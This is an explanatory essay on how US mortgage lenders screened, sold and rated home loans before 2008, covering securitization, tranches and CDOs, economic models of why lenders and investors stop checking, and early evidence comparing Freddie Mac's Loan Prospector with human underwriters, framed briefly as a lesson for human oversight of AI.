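# Loan screening, automated underwriting and credit ratings before 2008, and what they teach about AI oversight

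## How home loans were checked, sold and rated before 2008

Between the mid-1990s and 2006, US mortgage lenders changed how they decided who could borrow. Loan officers had long judged applicants from paper files and local knowledge, and the bank that made a loan usually kept it until the borrower paid it off. By 2006, many lenders relied on credit scores and software, and they sold most of their riskiest loans to investors, who could consult a credit rating without looking at a borrower's file. House prices then fell, borrowers defaulted in large numbers, and banks, pension funds and taxpayers lost money. Economists still disagree about how much of the damage came from weaker checking. Their evidence is also relevant to human oversight of AI, where a reviewer may rely on a machine's recommendation or someone else's approval instead of checking for themselves.

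### From keeping loans to selling them

An originator is the firm that makes a loan to the borrower, whether or not it keeps the loan. Screening is how a lender checks whether an applicant is likely to repay. In the decades before the 1970s, the typical originator was a bank or savings association that lent out its depositors' money and took the loss if a borrower stopped paying, so it had a reason to screen. *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff paper for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the collapse, calls this arrangement "originate-to-hold."

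The change began in the 1970s, largely through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. They pool the mortgages and sell investors securities paid from the borrowers' repayments, which is called securitization. They also guarantee the payments, for a fee that came to about 0.2 percentage points a year, so investors had little need to check the borrowers. Because Fannie and Freddie bore the losses when borrowers defaulted, their own underwriters re-examined every mortgage they bought until 1982, and audited a random sample after that. In the 1990s they also gave lenders automated underwriting programs, Fannie's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie's Loan Prospector, which used fixed rules or a statistical model to recommend whether to accept a loan application.

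Investment banks, commercial banks and mortgage companies ran a private market for loans outside the Fannie and Freddie system. Securities in this market typically carried no guarantee against default, so somebody had to judge how likely the loans were to default. Most of the debate about weakened loan checks concerns this market.

### What a lender could know about a borrower

Subprime loans went to borrowers with relatively poor credit histories, but the industry never settled on a single definition. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010) lists three, based on the loan's interest rate, whether the lender specialized in such lending, or the label on the security that the loan ended up in. In 2001, federal regulators described subprime borrowers as having one or more warning signs, such as recent missed payments, a bankruptcy in the past five years, or debt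 payments that took half of their monthly income. Alt-A loans, a related category, went to people with good credit but were risky for some other reason, often because nobody had documented the borrower's income.

Regulators also treated a low credit score as a warning sign. The usual score, FICO, ranks borrowers by the probability of a bad credit event in the next two years, anything from one missed payment to bankruptcy. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a safer borrower. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, point out that the formula uses credit history and outstanding debt but not income or assets.

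The score is a standard example of hard information, which consists of facts about a borrower that a lender can record and a third party can verify. Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, add that hard information is quantitative and easy to store, and that its content does not depend on who collected it. Soft information is what a lender learns about a borrower but cannot easily document or let others verify. For example, a loan officer may hear that an applicant's employer is about to lay people off, or may find the explanation for a missed payment convincing. Gathering soft information takes effort, and a later buyer of the loan cannot see whether the lender made that effort.

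A low-documentation loan is one that a lender makes without full proof of the borrower's income or assets. The lender has less hard information, so the decision depends more on whatever soft information it chooses to collect. Lenders once reserved such loans for wealthy entrepreneurs with irregular earnings. Keys, Piskorski and colleagues (2013), in *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust*, put the low-documentation share of new subprime loans below 20 percent before 2000 and close to 50 percent by 2006. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, give figures that imply a smaller rise, from about 31 percent in 1999 to 42 percent in 2006.

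### One loan from application to investor

Ashcraft and Schuermann, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traced a pool of 3,949 subprime loans worth $881 million. New Century Financial, the second-largest subprime lender at the time, made the loans in the second quarter of 2006. The average loan was for $223,221, and the average borrower had a FICO score of 626. More than half of the borrowers were refinancing.

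A borrower near those averages probably has a loan with an interest rate that is fixed for two years and then floats. Ashcraft and Schuermann calculate that on the simplest version of this loan, the monthly payment rises by 14 percent in month 25 and by another 12 percent in month 31, even if market rates do not change. Someone who started out paying 40 percent of income would end up paying about 50 percent. Ashcraft and Schuermann guess that lenders expected the borrower to refinance before the payments rose, which is easy while house prices are rising and hard once they fall.

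The borrower often applies through a broker, who deals with them directly and is well placed to notice a stated income that does not fit the job. But the broker collects a fee when the loan closes and has no stake in it afterward. If the borrower cannot afford the loan, they can lose the house.

The next firm, New Century, originated the loans. It grew by using FastQual, an automated internet system for submitting applications and getting preliminary approval. Its staff could still ask for documents, telephone an employer or question an appraisal, at a lower cost than anyone later in the chain. An originator then sells its loans at a small profit. In Ashcraft and Schuermann's illustration, $100 million of loans sell for $102 million. After the sale, a default costs the originator nothing unless it has broken one of its "representations and warranties", which are written promises about the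 loans. New Century made 26 of them for this pool, including that no loan was delinquent and that all complied with the law. An originator that breaks such a promise generally has to buy the loan back, and many contracts required the same for loans that defaulted very early. These promises protect buyers only if the originator has enough capital to honor them, and New Century filed for bankruptcy on April 2, 2007.

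A warehouse lender financed the loans between origination and sale. To protect itself, it might lend only $9 million against mortgages worth $10 million, and it could demand more collateral if it became concerned. New Century failed to meet such a demand a month before its bankruptcy.

Goldman Sachs arranged the deal. Its subsidiary bought the pool and transferred it to a trust, a legal shell that owns the loans and issues the securities. An arranger can study the originator's accounts and guidelines, interview its managers and inspect loan files. Goldman disclosed in the prospectus that New Century made case-by-case exceptions to its own guidelines, and that a substantial portion of the loans would probably be exceptions. Once the trust owned the loans, the holders of its securities bore the losses.

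Selling a loan like this can create two problems. The first is moral hazard, where the seller takes less care because the buyer will bear the loss and cannot see how much care was taken. For example, an originator might not call the borrower's employer because it will soon sell the loan. The second is adverse selection, where the better-informed side chooses what to trade at the other side's expense. For example, an originator might call the employer, learn that the borrower's job no longer exists, and sell that loan first.

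Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated the securities. They used models to estimate probable losses from the loan pool's recorded characteristics, and did only limited checking of the originator and of the arranger, which paid for the rating. A wrong rating could damage the agencies' reputations, but they had none of their own capital at risk.

At the end of the chain, an asset manager buys the securities for an investor such as a pension fund. The manager can see the spread of credit scores, the size of the loans relative to house values and the states where the houses are, and with enough time can also investigate the originator. The fund usually sets a mandate, for example that every bond must have an investment-grade rating, and compares the manager's returns with those of other managers. Ashcraft and Schuermann argue that this arrangement rewarded managers for buying whatever paid most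 within the permitted rating. They suspect that the first buyers did their own research and that later ones copied the purchases without doing any. Rating reliance means using a credit rating in place of one's own analysis of a security. The pension fund's members bear the loss, and they have almost no information about the loans.

Even a careful investor could doubt that checking was worth the money. If one investor pays to monitor the firm that collects the borrowers' payments, all the others benefit for free. Economists call such monitoring a public good, because it is hard to exclude the others from the benefit and one investor's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Each investor therefore waits for someone else to pay for it. Research on the loans themselves is only partly a public good, because an investor who keeps the findings private can trade on them.

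Some of the cost fell on people who held no securities. An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it, such as the loss in value of houses near a foreclosure. An oversight externality is one that arises because a firm has reduced its own checking.

### How tranches and CDOs divide the losses

The trust sells tranches, which are slices of the pool that bear losses in a set order. If the mortgages are worth 100 and the arranger creates an equity tranche of 5, a mezzanine tranche of 15 and a senior tranche of 80, the two junior tranches bear the first 20 of losses.

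| Loss on the pool | Equity (5) loses | Mezzanine (15) loses | Senior (80) loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 30 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

A senior buyer therefore needs to know only whether total losses could pass 20, not whether any particular borrower will repay. A statistical model seems well suited to estimating total losses.

The New Century pool had nearly these proportions, with 20.65 percent of its value ranking below the AAA classes. Borrowers also paid about 2.1 percentage points more in interest each year than the trust needed to pay its bondholders and fees, and this surplus absorbed losses before any tranche did. Using data up to August 2007, Ashcraft and Schuermann projected lifetime losses of 8.6 percent, or about 17 percent if borrowers could no longer refinance. Ignoring the surplus interest, losses of 8.6 percent would have wiped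 out every class rated A- or lower and part of the class rated A. Losses of 17 percent would have reached the AA+ class, just below AAA.

Mezzanine tranches were harder to sell than senior ones. Bankers solved this with the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a security that repackages tranches of other securities or loans into new tranches. "So we created the investor," a Credit Suisse banker told a conference, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report.

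A top rating on a CDO depended on the belief that the underlying pools would not go bad together. Suppose a CDO buys the mezzanine tranche from each of ten pools like the one above, and its own junior tranches take the first 20 percent of its losses. If two pools lose 20 each and the other eight lose no more than 5, two of the ten mezzanine tranches are worthless and the rest are untouched. The CDO loses 20 percent, and its senior buyers lose nothing. If all ten pools lose 12 instead, each mezzanine tranche loses 7 of its 15, so the CDO loses about 47 percent. Its senior tranche, the other 80 percent of the CDO, loses a third of its value, while the senior tranches of the original ten pools are still intact.

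Securities firms argued for that belief and the rating agencies accepted it, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Subprime borrowers then defaulted across many regions at once. This was a correlated failure, meaning that many firms went wrong at the same time because they shared a model, a rule or an assumption. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, which had arranged many of the CDOs, took some of the largest losses on top-rated tranches they had kept. Those losses are evidence against the idea that everyone in the chain knew the securities were poor and just passed them on.

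CDOs mattered to lending because they bought so many of the junior mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission cites a Lehman Brothers estimate that in June 2007 CDOs held $180 billion of the about $240 billion in junior private mortgage securities with investment-grade ratings.

### The growth of the market and its collapse

Ashcraft and Schuermann take the following figures from *Inside Mortgage Finance*, a trade publication. The last column shows securities issued in a year divided by loans made that year. It only approximates the share of loans sold, since loans were often sold a few months after they were made.

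| Year | Subprime loans made ($ billion) | Subprime securities issued ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 190 | 87 | 46% |
| 2003 | 335 | 195 | 58% |
| 2005 | 625 | 465 | 74% |
| 2006 | 600 | 449 | 75% |

Keys and colleagues put subprime loans at about 20 percent of new mortgage lending in 2006, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put them at 23.5 percent. The average privately securitized subprime loan took more than sixteen months to reach investors in 2000 but about five months in 2006. Subprime borrowers' average FICO scores hardly changed in these years, so an investor who watched only the scores would have missed that total borrowing against the home, including second mortgages, rose from 85 to 95 percent of its value.

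The main events ran as follows:

- **Mid-1990s.** Lenders begin making subprime loans on a modest scale, about $65 billion in 1995. The FICO score becomes the most widely used measure of credit quality.
- **Late 1990s.** Subprime loans default faster than lenders expected, and the market briefly shrinks.
- **2001–2005.** Low interest rates and rising house prices revive it. Borrowers in trouble can sell or refinance, which hides weak loans.
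- **2006.** House prices peak early in the year. Issues of private mortgage securities, at $1.03 trillion, exceed the $905 billion from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and their government counterpart, Ginnie Mae.
- **2007.** Dozens of specialized subprime lenders fail in the first half of the year. In July the rating agencies downgrade tranches in almost half of the 2006 deals backed by first-mortgage subprime loans.
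- **2008.** Private securitization all but stops. On September 6 the government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which by then hold or guarantee $5.2 trillion of mortgages, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Government Sponsored Enterprises and the Financial Crisis* (2010).

### Three separate claims

Popular accounts of these years tend to treat three separate claims as one: that software replaced judgment, that loan sales weakened incentives, and that investors relied on ratings. Any one of them could be true even if the other two were false.

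Software replaced judgment if lenders stopped gathering and weighing soft information once a score and a program gave them an answer. A bank could do that and still keep every loan it made. It might even have fewer defaults, if the program predicts better than loan officers do. The useful comparison is between similar lending with and without the software.

Selling loans could weaken a lender's incentive to screen borrowers carefully, even if the lender used no computers. To measure this effect, researchers need loans that differ only in how easily the lender could sell them, and such loans are hard to find. Staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the size of the effect an open empirical question. They noted that originators and arrangers had lost billions of dollars, and that investors could ask for credit scores and often refused loan pools without them. They also wrote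 that securitization could have led to defaults in another way, by making credit cheaper and pushing up house prices, even if no lender took less care.

Whether investors relied on ratings is a separate question from how carefully lenders screened loans. Wing Chau, a CDO manager, told the Commission that he had relied on the agencies, but his account does not establish how the whole market behaved. Other investors may have studied the loans themselves and shared the agencies' optimism about house prices. Prices help distinguish these possibilities, because investors who did their own analysis would have paid different amounts for securities with the same rating but different loans behind them.

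The claims may still be linked in practice. Ashcraft and Schuermann believe that when asset managers stopped investigating, arrangers had less reason to investigate originators, and originators had less reason to turn borrowers away.

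## Theories of why lenders and investors stop checking

Ashcraft and Schuermann's account doesn't explain why buyers would keep paying full price for loans that nobody had screened, or who loses if buyers stop. Economists have built formal models to answer these questions. Some imply that there is too little checking, others imply that there is too much, and in one it is best if nobody checks at all.

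### A lender that expects to sell its loans

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, model a single lender, its borrowers and a group of competing investors. Events happen in this order:

1. A borrower applies for a loan. Some borrowers are safe, some are riskier but worth lending to at a higher interest rate, and some are bad, meaning that a loan to them loses money on average at any rate.
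2. The lender sees a hard signal about the borrower, such as a credit score, for free.
3. The lender decides whether to pay a cost, c, for a soft signal. The cost includes a loan officer's time, and the signal might be that an appraiser inflated the value of the house.
4. The lender offers a loan at some interest rate, or refuses.
5. With probability α, the lender sells the loan to investors. Otherwise it keeps the loan and bears any default.

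Investors see the hard signal and the interest rate, but they don't see the soft signal or whether the lender collected one, so neither can affect the price they pay. Because investors compete, the price equals the average repayment they expect from loans that look the same on paper.

Soft information is worth paying for only when the hard signal is middling. The lender can approve a loan at a low rate on a strong signal, or refuse one on a very weak signal, without further work. When the signal is middling, the lender can't tell the three types of borrower apart. Soft information then lets it offer safe borrowers the low rate they would otherwise find elsewhere and turn bad borrowers away.

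A lender that keeps its loans avoids the whole loss when it turns away a bad borrower. If it sells them, investors pay the same for a bad loan as for a good one, so turning the borrower away only loses the lender a sale. Rajan and colleagues prove that the lender can go on collecting soft information when α is below one level, and can rely on hard information alone when α is above a second level. In both cases investors know what the lender is doing and pay accordingly.

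### A worked example

Suppose a lender makes loans of 100 to applicants who look alike on paper. 90 percent would repay 108, and the other 10 percent would repay only 60. Screening an applicant costs 1 and always identifies the bad ones. These numbers are illustrative, and the amounts below are averages per applicant.

A lender that keeps all its loans earns 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 40 = 3.2 if it doesn't screen. If it screens, it lends only to the good applicants and earns 0.9 × 8 − 1 = 6.2, which is 3 more.

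Now suppose the lender sells each loan with probability α, and investors pay 108, as though it had screened out every bad applicant. Turning away a bad applicant saves the lender 40 if it would have kept the loan, but costs it a profit of 8 if it would have sold. One applicant in ten is bad, so screening pays only while

4(1 − α) − 0.8α > 1.

The lender screens loans until the share it sells, α, passes 0.625. The left side is 1.6 when it sells half its loans and 0.16 when it sells 80 percent.

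Investors who understand this will not pay 108 to a lender that sells 80 percent of its loans. Unscreened loans bring in 0.9 × 108 + 0.1 × 60 = 103.2 on average, so investors pay 103.2. Rajan and colleagues assume this foresight, writing that investors "cannot be fooled in equilibrium." At that price, the investors break even and the lender earns 3.2, so the lender bears the loss of the 3 that screening would have added.

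The lower price also makes bad loans less profitable to sell. At 103.2, the lender screens if 4(1 − α) − 0.32α > 1, which is true when α is below about 0.694. When α is between 0.625 and 0.694, neither price can last, because the lender would stop screening at 108 and start again at 103.2. The only stable outcome is for the lender to screen only some applicants. At α = 0.65, it screens 64 percent of them and investors pay about 106.15.

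| Case | Lender earns | Investors earn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender keeps all loans and screens | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Lender sells 80% unscreened, investors pay 103.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Lender sells 80% unscreened, investors pay 108 | 7.04 | −3.84 | 3.2 |

In the second case, the lender would benefit if it could prove that it would keep 40 percent of its loans. Investors could then safely pay 108 again, and the lender would earn 6.2. But this works only if the lender can't choose which loans to keep. Rajan and colleagues assume that it can't, because investors commonly picked loans at random from a basket that the lender offered. They also consider a lender that can choose, and that uses its soft information to keep the safe loans and sell the rest, including loans to borrowers it knows are bad. Investors then get worse loans even though the lender is still screening.

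The model leaves out that selling loans also frees capital for new lending and spreads risk among more people. If those benefits are worth more than the lost 3, selling unscreened loans could be better than keeping screened ones.

The soft signal can be a document as well as a loan officer's impression. In the version of the paper published in 2015, Rajan and colleagues base the distinction on whether the lender reports the information to investors. If investors will see neither a bank statement nor a loan officer's hunch, the lender has the same incentive to ignore both.

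### When the cost falls on other people

Weak screening creates an oversight externality only if the price of the loans fails to reflect it or the losses spread beyond the people who agreed to that price. In the second row of the table, the lender checks less but also receives less for its loans, and nobody else is worse off.

The simplest way this can happen is that buyers are mistaken. In the third row, investors keep paying 108 for unscreened loans. The lender earns 7.04, more than it earned as a careful lender, and the investors lose 3.84. They might make this mistake because they judge the loans by default rates from years when lenders kept more of them, or because they trust a rating that the agency had its own reasons to inflate. An investor's loss from overpaying is strictly a bad bargain rather than an externality, but it becomes an externality when the investor manages other people's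 money, as a pension fund does.

Deposit insurance can shift a bank's losses to the insurer even when nobody is mistaken. Suppose a bank uses government-insured deposits to buy unscreened loans. The depositors will be repaid whatever happens, so they have no reason to ask for more interest when the bank takes more risk. The bank's shareholders keep the profit in good years, but in a bad enough year the insurer pays for losses beyond the bank's own capital. Unless the insurer charges the bank for the extra risk, the bank is checking less at the insurer's expense.

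Forced sales also spread losses. A firm that urgently needs cash may have to sell its securities for less than they are worth. This pushes down the price of similar securities that other firms hold, and some of those firms may then have to sell too. The first firm had no reason to consider the other firms' losses when it decided how carefully to check.

A lender's decisions can affect other lenders because they all draw on the same applicants. This can make lending standards too strict as well as too loose.

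### Why investors leave the research to others

An investor who trades on private research reveals part of the findings to other traders. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) calculates how much, using a model in which traders can pay for information that partly predicts a security's return. Traders who learn good news buy the security, which raises its price. Other traders see the higher price and infer the good news without paying for it. They can't be sure, because the supply of the security also varies at random, and a high price may only mean that little of it is for sale.

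Traders go on paying for research until those who pay are no better off, after the cost, than those who don't. As long as some traders pay and others don't, the share of the research that the price reveals is

ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

Here c is the cost of the research, a is how strongly traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the part of the return that research can predict, divided by the variance of the part it can't. ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and the research findings, which gives the share of researchers' knowledge that the price reveals. Suppose n is 1, so that research can predict half of the variance in returns. If a × c is 0.1, the share is about 78 percent. Doubling the cost of the research lowers it to about 51 percent. Once a × c passes about 0.35, nobody does research.

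Without the random changes in supply, the market could not reach an equilibrium. The price would reveal everything investors could learn from research, so nobody would pay for research. But if nobody paid, the price would contain none of that information, and an investor could profit by paying for it.

Investigating a pool of several thousand mortgages is expensive, so the theory gives a reason to expect investors to do little of it. It gives less reason to expect that they were fooled, because the uninformed traders in the model have watched prices and returns long enough to know how they are related. But buyers of new kinds of mortgage securities had only a few years of returns to learn from, mostly while house prices were rising. Grossman and Stiglitz also left open whether society would gain from more research, so their result does not show that investors did too little.

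### Booms that use up information

A lender has less need to know about a borrower if it can recover its money by selling the borrower's property. *Collateral Booms and Information Depletion* (Asriyan, Laeven and Martín, 2021) models what happens when many lenders reason this way at once. In the model, lenders finance business projects, some of which allow the owner to run off with the income. A lender can pay an expert to screen a project or demand collateral such as real estate. Once an expert has screened a project, everyone knows how good it is for as long as it lasts. The economy's stock of information therefore grows with new screening and shrinks as old projects become obsolete.

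When real estate prices rise, business owners can borrow against their property and start more unscreened projects. These projects compete for workers, so wages rise and the return on every project falls, which makes screening less worth paying for. Output grows during the boom, but the stock of information about borrowers shrinks. When property prices fall, lenders can no longer rely on collateral, and they also know less about their borrowers than before the boom. Rebuilding that information takes time because the best experts can screen only so many projects and the next best cost more.

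The stock of screened projects can take years to recover after screening falls. Suppose a tenth of screened projects become obsolete each year, and new screening replaces just enough to keep the stock at 100. If screening halves for five years, the stock falls to about 80. Five years after screening returns to its old level, the stock is still only about 88.

Asriyan and colleagues find that lenders in their basic model screen slightly too much during a boom. People already have a reason to screen, because they foresee that screened projects will be valuable in a bust and can sell them at a price that reflects this. They screen too much because each of them ignores how their own screened projects raise wages and crowd out unscreened ones. A government that wanted the best outcome would tax screening. Lenders screen too little only if something stops people from collecting the full value of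 information. For example, a few powerful buyers might underpay for screened projects, or experts might learn from each other's work without paying for it.

Asriyan and colleagues also tested their central prediction on US companies. They used the length of a company's main lending relationship to measure how much its lender knew about it. To isolate the effect of property values, they compared cities, because falling interest rates raise real estate prices more where land for building is scarce. As the model predicts, companies had shorter lending relationships when their real estate was worth more. The length of a relationship is only a rough measure of what a lender knows, however, and the test covered only corporate loans. A mortgage lender could reason the same way about a house it expects to rise in value, but the test does not show that any did.

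### How one lender's standards affect another's applicants

An applicant rejected by one bank stays in the market and can apply to another. *A Dynamic Theory of Lending Standards* (Fishman, Parker and Straub, 2020) models this. In the model, good and bad borrowers look alike on public information such as credit scores. Each bank can either lend to anyone who applies or pay to investigate applicants, for example by interviewing them or verifying their income. Banks can't see whether another bank has already rejected someone. They investigate only when the share of good applicants falls below a certain level.

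The market can settle into either of two states. In one simulation by Fishman and colleagues, 95 percent of new borrowers are good, and an investigation catches 80 percent of the bad ones. With these numbers, banks start to investigate when fewer than about 87 percent of applicants are good. If no bank investigates, bad borrowers get their loans and leave, so the pool of applicants stays at 95 percent good and 5 percent of loans go bad. If every bank investigates, rejected borrowers stay in the pool and try again, so only about 81 percent of applicants are good. Investigation then barely reduces defaults, to about 4.6 percent of loans, and good borrowers pay for it through a markup that rises from about 1.4 to 4.8 percent of the amount borrowed.

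A temporary shock can push the market from the first state to the second. In the simulation, Fishman and colleagues cut the number of good borrowers entering the market. The market recovers when the cut lasts 1.25 periods, but when it lasts 2.25 periods, banks begin to investigate, the pool gets worse, and standards stay tight even after the good borrowers return. Each bank acts sensibly but ignores the bad applicants it passes on to others. Fishman and colleagues suggest that a temporary government loan guarantee could prevent this shift.

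In the basic model, one lender's choices affect other lenders, but the harm comes from too much checking. The result can change if easy credit attracts bad borrowers who would not otherwise have applied. A bank with loose standards then worsens the pool for every bank, and a minimum standard for all of them can help. This version seems closer to what people feared about the 2000s. Fishman and colleagues also describe a 2021 model by the economist Kinda Hachem in which banks with limited resources spend too much effort finding borrowers and too little checking them.

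They also show that banks investigate borrowers more when each loan uses up scarce capital, because the banks want to save that capital for the best borrowers. Selling loans frees capital, so by the same logic it could reduce screening even if the bank still bore every loss from default. This mechanism would differ from moral hazard, and investors would find it harder to fix by making the lender share the losses.

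Fishman and colleagues say that their model is unlikely to apply where borrowers can't easily go from lender to lender, or where lending decisions depend only on public information. For example, it does not describe a lender that approves everyone above a certain credit score without checking anything else.

### The case for not checking

*Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmström, 2020) argues that markets can work better when nobody checks. People often need to sell securities, or borrow against them, at short notice. This is easy when neither side knows more than the other, but if one side might have done research, the other has to worry about being cheated. The paper shows that debt is the best security for this purpose, because it pays a fixed amount unless the issuer defaults, so there is little to gain from researching it. Debt backed by other debt is better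 still. The paper concludes that making a security harder to research, for example by making it more complicated, could even help.

Suppose a bank owns a senior tranche that will pay 80 if its mortgage pool does well and 60 if the pool does badly. The pool has a 2 percent chance of doing badly, so the tranche is worth 79.6. The bank needs cash and asks a hedge fund to lend against the tranche. The fund could pay 1 to find out how the pool will do. If it were going to lend 79.6, knowing this would save it 19.6 in 2 percent of cases, or about 0.4 on average. That is less than the 1 it would have to pay, so the fund lends the full amount without checking.

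Bad news about house prices then raises the chance that the pool does badly to 10 percent, and the tranche is now worth 78. If the fund lent 78, research would save it 18 in 10 percent of cases, or 1.8 on average, so it would investigate and might refuse to lend. The bank can avoid this by asking for only 70, because the research would then save the fund no more than it costs. The news has reduced the value of the tranche by 1.6 but the amount the bank can borrow by 9.6. If the bank was counting on that money, it may have to sell other assets quickly. Dang and colleagues argue that this is how a modest shock becomes a financial crisis, and why the period before it is so calm.

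One can consistently hold that originators should have screened more and that investors were right not to duplicate the work, because the two kinds of checking do different things. In the example of the lender, screening happens before the loan is made and prevents a loss of 40. The hedge fund does its research after the mortgages have been made, so it can't improve them and only helps the fund avoid a loss that someone else will bear.

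If no investor looks at the loans, an originator that screens well may get no better price than one that doesn't. Dang and colleagues take the quality of the underlying project as given, so their model can't show how much damage this does. In their model, crises also result from the same arrangement that works so well in normal times. Gorton and another economist, Guillermo Ordoñez, take a middle position in a related model. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A good paper and model of (part of) the financial crisis* (2012), they write that a planner acting for society would produce more information than private lenders do, but would not always want to remove the risk of a crisis.

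### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Loan sales weaken screening (Rajan and colleagues) | As lenders sell more loans, interest rates follow credit scores and other hard information more closely. Models fitted to older loans predict too few defaults, especially where soft information matters most, as with low-documentation loans. |
| Investors free-ride on research (Grossman and Stiglitz) | Prices reflect some of the differences between securities, and more of them where research is cheap. |
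| Rising collateral values replace screening (Asriyan and colleagues) | Lenders screen less where property prices rise, even on loans that they keep. |
| Lenders share a pool of applicants (Fishman and colleagues) | When some banks tighten their standards, others see worse applicants. Standards can stay tight long after a shock has passed. |
| Ignorance is efficient (Dang and colleagues) | Investors do little research before a crisis. After bad news, they lend less against the same collateral and don't just charge more. |

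The last row draws partly on a second paper by the same three economists, *The Information View of Financial Crises* (2020), which also predicts that these markets will be opaque on purpose.

Rajan and colleagues tested their predictions on subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006. Loan sales and house prices rose together in those years, so a decline in screening could fit either the first theory or the third. This is another reason to look for loans that differ only in how easily the lender could sell them. Interest rates may have followed credit scores more closely simply because the scores became more accurate, but that would not by itself explain why defaults were higher than older models predicted.

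Prices can show whether investors had the foresight that Rajan and colleagues assume. If they did, they would have paid less in 2005 for loans from an originator that had stopped screening. Otherwise, the discount would have appeared only once borrowers began to default.

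## Evidence from the adoption of automated underwriting

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed the loans they bought both before and after they introduced automated underwriting in the mid-1990s, so researchers can separate the effects of the software from those of loan sales more easily than in the private market. Automated underwriting could make lending riskier if the program were worse than a person at telling safe applicants from risky ones. It could also do so if the program were better at this but the company running it set a looser cutoff for everyone.

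### How the first systems worked

Before 1990, the underwriters who decided on mortgage applications worked with limits. A borrower's debt payments, for instance, normally could not exceed 36 percent of income. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) calls these limits knockout rules. An application that met all of them was easy to approve. When an application broke one, the underwriter had to decide whether, say, an excellent credit history made up for heavy debts. Underwriters had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because few mortgages default and each underwriter saw only a small number of those that did.

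When homeowners rushed to refinance, lenders ran short of underwriters, so some firms tried programming computers to do what good underwriters did. Countrywide, a large lender, built such a system by observing its own experts and began using it widely in 1993. These systems were fast and consistent, but they reproduced the experts' errors along with their skill. Foote and colleagues quote an industry professional who wrote that by 1995 people seriously doubted the systems' accuracy.

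Freddie Mac took a different approach with Loan Prospector, which it tested with lenders in 1994 and released in 1995. Its analysts used records of past loans to estimate how strongly each characteristic predicted default, and built the program's rules from the results. For most applications, the program returned either "accept" or "caution." Freddie Mac would buy loans rated "accept" without further analysis. A human underwriter had to review applications rated "caution" and could still approve them. Lenders could not see the formula.

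Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter in the same year. The developers' paper, *Desktop Underwriter* (McDonald, Pepe and colleagues, 1997), describes an expert system that combined rules of thumb with statistics. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025, revised 2026) reports that the early versions mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines. Around 1997, Fannie Mae switched to rules much like Freddie Mac's.

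Freddie Mac also produced a one-page paper scorecard, the Gold Measure Worksheet, which shows the kind of trade-off that statistical rules allowed. An underwriter added up "risk units," and a loan with 15 or fewer met Freddie Mac's standards. In one example from Foote and colleagues, a hypothetical borrower makes a 10 percent down payment, has a credit score above 790 and owes debt payments of more than 50.5 percent of income. The debts add 30 units and the credit score subtracts 16, so the loan passes with 14. Another borrower makes the same down payment and has debt payments below 32.6 percent of income, but has a credit score of 640. That loan gets 17 units and fails. Under the old 36 percent limit on debt payments, the first borrower, not the second, would normally have had trouble qualifying.

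Research at the time supported giving debt less weight. *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages*, a 1996 article by Avery, Bostic and other Federal Reserve economists, reported that the initial ratio of debt payments to income was at best weakly related to default after allowing for other factors. Foote and colleagues explain that borrowers typically default when they lose income while owing more than the house is worth, and someone who loses a job cannot pay even if the payments once looked comfortable. But most of the loans behind these findings had presumably passed the old limits, so borrowers with very high ratios would have been rare among them and would usually have had something else in their favor.

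### Software against human reviewers

The best-known test of accuracy is a 2002 study by Susan Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn. It used nearly 1,000 loans that a major lender made in 1993 and 1994 and that Freddie Mac bought in 1995 as part of an affordable-housing program. Freddie Mac's quality-control staff found that the loans fell outside its guidelines, and human underwriters then spent six months re-examining all of them. Gates, Perry and Zorn ran the same loans through reconstructions of the 1995 and 2000 versions of Loan Prospector, then checked which borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind by mid-2001.

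Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, which owned the program and supplied the data. The table shows their results as reproduced by Foote and colleagues. A delinquency rate of 1 equals the average for the whole sample.

| Who or what assessed the loans | Share accepted | Delinquency rate, accepted loans | Delinquency rate, other loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
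| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | 0.21 | 1.63 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87.3% | 0.70 | 3.08 |

The loans that the underwriters accepted did slightly worse than the ones they rejected. About a fifth of the sample consisted of loans that the 1995 version of the program accepted but the underwriters had rejected, and those went bad at 0.21 times the average rate. More than a quarter consisted of loans that the underwriters accepted but the program had marked "caution," and those went bad at 1.75 times the average rate. Freddie Mac staff also scored 700 of the loans with the paper worksheet in a few hours, and the loans that failed it were nine times as likely as the others to fall 30 days behind.

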